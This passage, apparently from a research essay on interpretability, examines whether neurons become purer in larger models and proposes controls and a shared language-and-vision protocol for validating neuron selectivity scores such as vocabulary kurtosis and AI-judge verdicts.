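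The toy network results contradict the capacity theory's prediction about the share of pure neurons. When there were fewer neurons than features, the situation the theory describes, adding neurons raised the share toward its peak. The theory predicts a falling share of Rosetta Neurons, which Dravid and colleagues observe. The most likely reason for the conflict is that Jermyn and colleagues kept the number of features fixed, so adding neurons left fewer features per neuron, whereas the theory assumes that a larger network also represents more features. It is unknown how fast the number of features grows with size in real language models.

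For the polarization claim, the most important disagreement is about features that small models already represent. In the capacity theory, these features become purer as a network grows, and this is the main reason mean isolation rises. But Gurnee and colleagues found that single neurons and small groups of neurons identified parts of speech about equally well at every model size, and that the smallest models represented some simple properties of text more sparsely than larger models did. The difference between averages and selected groups can't explain this, because the study compared the best neurons for the same features at every size. Splitting could explain it if the larger models had replaced one neuron for a broad feature with several purer neurons for narrower features, but the study's labels were too broad to show whether the narrower neurons were purer.

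## Controls that would validate the scores

It is hard to tell whether neurons become purer in larger models when the scores used to measure purity may themselves change with model size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists "the proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems. Researchers have published some controls that would help, mostly for sparse autoencoders. Others, such as planting known mixtures in real models, are proposals.

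### Two scores with the same trend

The fourth premise is that the language score and the vision score measure the same property. The language score, vocabulary kurtosis, describes a neuron's output weights, while the vision score, the judge's verdict, describes the images that activate a neuron. Dravid and colleagues report the same divergence in both, but different properties can change together, so this agreement doesn't validate either score.

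Model size could raise the language and vision scores for different reasons, such as greater width in language and better pictures in vision. The results could also have shown only a few patterns. If each group's trend were equally likely to rise or fall, the vision results would match the language pattern by chance one time in four.

A more direct test would apply both scores to the same neurons. Dravid and colleagues already show a language model the 20 passages that most strongly activate a language neuron and ask it to summarise the concept. They could also ask the model for the yes-or-no verdict they use in vision. If both scores track isolation, neurons with high kurtosis should pass more often than low-kurtosis neurons in the same layer, at every model size. Disagreement would count against the fourth premise more strongly than agreement would support it, because a neuron for a stock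 phrase could do well on both scores while responding weakly to many other things.

Researchers could also use a score that is calculated the same way in both settings. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, reduce each autoencoder entry's activations to on or off and measure how coherent the resulting sets are. Their score needs no concept labels and no separate model to judge similarity. They tested it on vision and vision-language models, so its behaviour on text is unknown. Applying it to neurons with graded activity would require choosing a cutoff for "on".

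### Networks with known features

The strongest control is a network whose features the researcher constructed, because the researcher can then calculate isolation and compare it with each selectivity score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports such a test for scores that rate sparse autoencoders.

The artificial data come from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which places 16,384 features in a space of 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. The features range from common to rare, some tend to occur together, and many belong to families in which a specific feature can appear only when its general parent does. Researchers can adjust all of these properties and the number of dimensions.

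Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on these data and measured how closely their entries matched the true features. He also included deliberately damaged autoencoders and a perfect one built from the true features. One established score rates an autoencoder by how well removing some of its entries corrects a biased classifier. At the score's usual setting, the perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. At another setting, the score's correlation with true quality was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score worse.

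Two of Chanin's other findings matter for comparing models of different sizes. When he varied the artificial data, the same score's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 at its usual setting. (He ran each variation only once, so some of that range may be noise.) A score that works in one model may therefore fail in another, which is the risk behind the second premise. A more reliable score, based on sparse probes, reached its ceiling too early, with accuracy above 0.99 on one set of tasks for almost every trained autoencoder, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

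Neither score in the Dravid study can use these data directly, because the data include no neurons, vocabulary or images. A researcher could test vocabulary kurtosis by adapting a task that Jermyn and colleagues used. In that task, a fixed random matrix compresses 512 features into 64 numbers, which the network takes as input. The network must output the same features as compressed by a second fixed random matrix. Each column of the second matrix is the output vector for one feature, so it can stand in for a token's output vector. The researcher can switch on one feature at a time to measure each neuron's isolation, then compute the kurtosis of that neuron's output weights over the 512 columns.

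This design would quickly show the effect of width, because a neuron whose output weights point exactly along one column would score about 6 at a width of 64 and about 55 at a width of 256. A full test would vary isolation, feature frequency and width separately. A valid score should change with isolation and stay nearly constant when only frequency or width changes.

Jermyn and colleagues also changed purity without changing network size. When they started training with biases near −1, networks that directly recovered the features became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with no loss of accuracy. A researcher could compare these networks with more polysemantic ones of the same size, after checking that the method works in the adapted task. Negative biases raise activation kurtosis by themselves, so kurtosis should be calculated from activity before the nonlinearity.

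A feature's frequency can affect a neuron's purity as well as its score. In experiments on artificial data, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that autoencoder features became more monosemantic as the true features became sparser. Changing the frequency and retraining would therefore not separate its effect on the score from its effect on purity, so the researcher would need to compare neurons with the same measured purity.

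Passing these tests would not show that a score works in real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test, since a method that fails under such favourable conditions is unlikely to work elsewhere. Chanin also points out that scores based on written explanations need features that mean something in ordinary language, and the artificial features don't. The image judge has a similar problem, so it needs a test with real images.

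### Planted mixtures in real models

A planted mixture makes a known change to a neuron whose exact purity is unknown. This proposal starts with two neurons, A and B, that appear pure and have uncorrelated activations. After rescaling both to a variance of one, the researcher combines them:

mixed activation = √p · activation of A + √(1 − p) · activation of B

The mixture has a variance of one, and A contributes a share p of it. If B doesn't respond to A's main feature, that feature's share of the mixture's variance is exactly p times its share of A's variance, even if A was not pure. For example, a feature that accounts for 90% of A's variance accounts for 45% of the variance of an equal mixture. The researcher can scale the two output weight vectors to the same length and combine them in the same proportions. The scores need only the activations and the weights, so the researcher doesn't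 have to put the mixture back into the model.

The table applies this to an idealised pair. In the output example, each neuron has a cosine of 0.5 with a different token, and the vocabulary has 50,304 tokens. In the image example, neuron A responds to parrots and neuron B to bicycles. Of the 50,000 images, 500 show parrots and 500 show bicycles. Within each group, the response averages ten times its standard deviation.

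| Share from neuron A | Isolation of A's feature | Vocabulary kurtosis, width 768 | Vocabulary kurtosis, width 5,120 | Bicycles expected in the top 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Infinite | 0.70 | 31 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.57 | 25 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.36 | 16 | Almost 0 |
| 55% | 1.2 | 0.34 | 15 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.34 | 15 | 10 |

Kurtosis drops by 18% or 19% with the first 10% of mixing and hardly changes between 60% and 50%. The judge's grid changes mostly when the mixture is nearly even, because until then it contains almost nothing but parrots. So both scores can fall with purity but respond to different parts of the range. Purifying neurons from 60% to 90% would raise vocabulary kurtosis without changing the images the judge is given.

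An equal mixture halves vocabulary kurtosis at both widths, but the absolute drop is about 0.4 in the narrow model and 15 in the wide one. The score therefore passes a test that requires the same proportional drop at every size but fails one that requires the same absolute drop. Passing the proportional test does not make raw scores comparable across widths, because the wider model's neurons start from a much higher score.

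Mixing can also reveal high scores that come from an artefact, because a score that measures purity should not rise when two unrelated neurons are mixed. Suppose two neurons each have a cosine of 0.2 with the direction shared by 100 under-trained tokens and are otherwise unrelated. At width 5,120, each scores about 40, but their equal mixture scores about 95, because the shared component adds up while the rest partly cancels.

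For vision models, the researcher would plant mixtures of two neurons at several proportions p in every model and plot the judge's pass rate against p. The curves for different models should coincide. If the pass rate at 55% were higher in larger models, the judge would be more lenient on those models. The main limitation is that a mixture of two neurons may be easier or harder to recognise than one of the model's own mixed neurons, which may combine dozens of weak features. Testing mixtures of five or ten neurons would show whether this matters.

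### How high the scores go by chance

A trend in selectivity scores with model size is convincing only if it exceeds the trend in units that could not have become purer, such as those in untrained networks. Dravid and colleagues used untrained networks to check the number of matches but did not report selectivity scores for those networks.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) shows why a control with random weights would be worth running. The study trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote explanations for 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used each explanation to judge whether marked tokens activated the latent. In many cases, the scores for trained and random models were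 similar, and they rose with model size for both.

Heap and colleagues suspect that the rise comes from the autoencoders. They made each one 64 times as wide as the vectors it was trained on, so larger models got larger autoencoders, whose entries could be more specific. Entries from random models also tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, whereas those from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. These results are for entries learned by an autoencoder, and single neurons in a random network may score much worse. But the experiment shows that an interpretability score can rise with model size even when the model has learned nothing.

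The test would be straightforward to repeat on neurons. One of the random versions keeps the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. This makes it a better comparison than a network at the start of training, whose weights can be on a very different scale. If the judge's pass rate rose as much in random OpenCLIP models as in trained ones, the trend would not be evidence of learned purity.

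Another baseline is to rotate a layer's activations, which keeps what the model has learned but removes whatever distinguishes individual neurons from other directions. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) used random mixtures of a layer's neurons to test which neurons recur across models. Selectivity scores could also be computed for these rotated units, each of which should isolate almost nothing.

For the image judge, rotated units would give an estimate of the false-positive rate at each model size. Suppose the judge passes 15% of rotated units in a small model and 25% in a large one, and recognises 90% of monosemantic neurons in both. If its pass rate for Rosetta Neurons rises from 50% to 56%, the corrected share of monosemantic neurons rises only from 47% to 48%:

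corrected share = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Rotated units mix thousands of neurons, so they may be easier for the judge to reject than neurons that mix two or three features. The estimate may therefore be too low, and planted mixtures would be a harder test.

For vocabulary kurtosis, ordinary random vectors are a misleading baseline. In the simple model of unrelated token vectors, a random vector scores close to zero at every width, so subtracting its score would not remove the width effect. A better baseline is a random vector tilted towards one token's vector until the two have a chosen cosine. The researcher can then find a real neuron's equivalent cosine by varying the chosen cosine until the tilted vector gets the same score as the neuron in that model.

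For example, a score of 5 at width 768 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.82 with one token, while a score of 15 at width 5,120 corresponds to a cosine of only 0.42. Kurtosis would triple while alignment fell by about half. Using each model's real token vectors in this calculation would also account for vocabulary size and for tokens with similar directions. The equivalent cosine describes only the neuron's output, and no single cosine can describe a neuron that spreads its effect over many tokens.

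Early layers add a further complication, because their outputs may not yet be in a form that can be meaningfully compared with the final token vectors. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) examined a common shortcut that applies the final token vectors to a model's intermediate states. In more than half the layers of OPT-125M, the smallest OPT model in the Dravid matching runs, the shortcut's top prediction was often just the input token. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the shortcut favoured some tokens so strongly that its average predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits. If the shortcut works better in larger models, vocabulary kurtosis could rise with model size for that reason.

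Belrose and colleagues correct the problem by training a linear map for each layer that translates its states into the final form. A researcher could pass each neuron's output weights through the same map before calculating kurtosis. But the map is also trained, and might concentrate any vector on a few tokens. Passing random vectors through it would show how much of the score comes from the map.

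### The same inputs and the same standard of judgement

The simplest improvement is to use one fixed set of photographs for OpenCLIP and DINOv2, and one fixed set of text for all the language models. This would remove differences between image generators, though a fixed set can still contain more examples of the features one model has learned than of those another has learned.

The choice of examples matters as much as the collection. Hu and colleagues sampled at random from the inputs that activate a unit, which makes a second feature easier to find. For neurons that are never completely silent, a better rule may be to choose inputs in proportion to how much they contribute to the neuron's variance:

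chance of choosing an input ∝ (activation − mean activation)²

For rare features, the share of chosen inputs that show a feature then estimates that feature's share of the variance. If a neuron responds to parrots at strength 10 and to equally common bicycles at strength 7, about 13 of 20 chosen images will show parrots and 7 will show bicycles. That ratio of 1.9 is close to the true isolation of 2. If the 20 images were instead chosen for the strongest responses, they would all show parrots.

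This proposal would give the judge a task that closely follows the definition of isolation. It works badly for common features, because much of their variance comes from inputs where the feature is absent. It also makes the sample depend on outliers, so the researcher should look separately at any neuron whose variance comes from a few inputs.

The judge should not be able to infer which model or group a neuron comes from. Dravid and colleagues' prompt mentions neither, but the heatmaps might give clues, since the smallest OpenCLIP model divides images into patches 16 pixels wide and the next three use 14. Drawing all heatmaps on the same grid and mixing neurons from different models in random order would remove the most obvious clues.

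People should also label some neurons at every model size, without seeing the AI judge's answers. To estimate a sensitivity of around 80% to within five percentage points, they would need to label about 250 monosemantic neurons in each model, plus a similar number of polysemantic ones to estimate the false-positive rate. With 100 of each, the margin would be about eight points. Comparing their labels with the judge's can show whether it has become more lenient, but people who see only the images that activate a neuron most strongly will miss the same weaker features the judge misses.

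### Comparing the same kinds of neuron

Even a well-calibrated score can mislead if the Rosetta neurons are a more exclusive group in larger models. A simple control is to choose a fixed share of neurons at every size, such as the best-matching 1% in each third of the network. Using the same partner model at every size would also prevent growth in the partner from changing which neurons have a counterpart. But if that partner is small, neurons for features it never learned will have no match.

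Comparisons between models also need to control for how often neurons fire. Suppose that in every model, frequently firing neurons have a mean score of 10 and rarely firing ones have a mean of 40. If the rarely firing group makes up 40% of Rosetta Neurons in one model and 60% in another, the overall means are 22 and 28, even though each group scores the same in both models. Giving the two groups equal weight removes this difference, making the mean 25 in both.

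Matching neurons on firing rate can hide real gains in monosemanticity. Suppose a neuron responds to parrots on 1% of images and to bicycles on another 1%, so it fires on about 2%. If it stops responding to bicycles, its firing rate halves because it has become more monosemantic. Matching would compare the original neuron only with neurons that fire on about 2% of images, which would exclude the improved version. Researchers should therefore report results with and without matching, and should not treat a trend that disappears after matching as disproved.

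The best way to hold the feature constant is to follow the same neuron across model sizes. A researcher could match neurons in Pythia-410M with neurons in Pythia-6.9B, rather than matching Pythia with OPT, and compare isolation within each pair. This would address the most important conflict in the earlier studies, which is about features that small models already represent. A rise in isolation from 1 to 9 need not prevent a match, because the two neurons would still correlate at 0.67 in the model of matching that Dravid and colleagues use.

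Tracked pairs exclude neurons that split into several narrower ones and over-represent neurons whose responses changed little, so they can show whether persistent neurons became purer, but not what happened to the whole population. Dravid and colleagues report that matching two models takes 4 to 192 GPU-hours, depending on size, so tracking neurons across a few sizes is feasible for a research group that has already run the original comparison.

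### Causal tests and explanation checks

Causal tests change something and observe the result, which can rule out coincidence. On the input side, a researcher can write new examples that contain a proposed feature and check whether the neuron responds. The sentence test that Avrahamy and colleagues ran on parts of neurons works this way, using a set-up from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues.

Passing the sentence test shows that a description captures something that activates the neuron, but it is weak evidence of isolation. With 40 matching and 40 non-matching sentences, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations is enough to pass, so the two sets of activations can overlap heavily. A neuron that responds equally to French and to chess could pass the test with either description. To test isolation, the researcher also needs to search for strong activations that do not fit the description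 and measure how much of the variance they account for.

An explanation's score also depends on the statistic used. Suppose a neuron fires on all 50 border collies in a set of 50,000 images and on nothing else, and the explanation is "dogs". If 6,000 of the images show dogs, the explanation covers every activating image and correctly excludes 88% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 94%. Its F1 score is only 0.02, because fewer than 1% of the dogs are border collies. To check a statistic, researchers can make a correct explanation too broad or too narrow and confirm that its score drops sharply.

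A researcher can test vocabulary kurtosis by raising a neuron's activation and recording which tokens become more likely. If these differ from the tokens closest to the neuron's output weights, vocabulary kurtosis describes an effect the neuron does not have. Belrose and colleagues similarly checked that changing an intermediate state affected their lens and the model in the same way. Repeating the activation test across layers and model sizes would show where vocabulary kurtosis is meaningful.

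Disabling a neuron measures its importance, which can fall with model size because more neurons share the work. Comparing the damage on the neuron's preferred text with the damage on other text is more informative, because it measures how specific the neuron's effect is. If disabling a French neuron increases error by 8% on French and 0.4% on other text in a small model, and by 0.2% and 0.01% in a large one, the neuron in the large model is less important but equally specific, because the damage is 20 times as great on French in both models.

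A specific effect from disabling a neuron does not prove that the neuron isolates one feature. A neuron might respond to both French and chess, while later layers use its output only for French. Disabling it would then harm only French, even if chess accounted for half of the variance in its activity. Conversely, a neuron that isolates one feature could affect many kinds of text if the model uses that feature for many purposes. Causal tests can therefore confirm a proposed function, but showing isolation requires measuring the neuron's activity.

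### One protocol for language and vision

The following protocol is also a proposal. It uses the same measurement for text and images by treating tokens and image patches as equivalent units, which avoids averaging a neuron's response over a whole image.

1. Choose one language family and one vision family whose models differ as little as possible except in size. Use the same text or photographs, and the same partner model, throughout each family.
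2. Before calculating any scores, select the best-matching 1% of neurons in each third of every network, a random sample of the rest, and a set of neurons tracked across sizes.
3. For each neuron, draw 50 tokens or patches in proportion to their contribution to its variance. Show each in context, with its position marked.
4. Ask a judge who does not know the model or group to find the largest set of examples that one feature explains. If that set contains a share q of the examples, estimate isolation as q / (1 − q).
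5. Hide planted mixtures, rotated units and units from random networks among the neurons at every size. Have people label some of the same neurons.
6. Report the median and several percentiles of q, with and without adjustment for firing rate. Calculate vocabulary kurtosis and the original top-20 verdict for the same neurons where possible.

Language and vision judges would see different material, so the researchers would have to use the planted mixtures to verify that a given q means the same thing in both. If a 60–40 mixture receives an average q of 0.6 in language and 0.8 in vision, the raw estimates are not comparable. They would also have to decide in advance how broad a feature can be, using the same rule in both settings as far as possible.

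The protocol cannot reliably distinguish between individual neurons with high isolation. With 50 examples, there is about a 44% chance that none falls outside the main feature of a neuron with isolation 60, and about a 92% chance for a neuron with isolation 600, so many neurons of both kinds would get the same perfect result. Averaging over hundreds of neurons would help only if the judge made very few mistakes. The protocol could therefore detect a rise in isolation from 1 to 10, but probably not the extreme purification that the capacity theory predicts for the most important features.

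A flat result would be evidence against rising isolation only if the test could detect a rise. The researchers should check this by planting differences as small as the improvement they are looking for and seeing whether the test detects them. Unless otherwise noted, the table assumes that the judge passes this check.

| Result | Effect on the claim that Rosetta Neurons isolate features better in larger models |
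|---|---|
| q rises in the fixed-share group and in tracked neurons, in both language and vision, while planted mixtures score the same at every size | Strong support |
| q rises in the fixed-share group but not in tracked neurons | Partial support: larger models have purer matched neurons, but persistent neurons do not improve |
| The mean of q rises but the median does not | Support only for a minority of Rosetta Neurons |
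| q rises in only one of the two settings | Support in that setting, but evidence against a shared effect |
| The rise disappears after adjustment for firing rate | Unclear: neurons may respond to rarer features, or may fire less because they are purer |
| The original scores rise, but equivalent cosines stay flat or rotated and random units rise just as much | Weakened: the original trend is not good evidence of isolation |
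| q is flat or falls in both the fixed-share group and tracked neurons, in both settings | Refuted for the models and range of isolation tested |
| Planted mixtures score differently across sizes, and calibration does not correct it | No conclusion |
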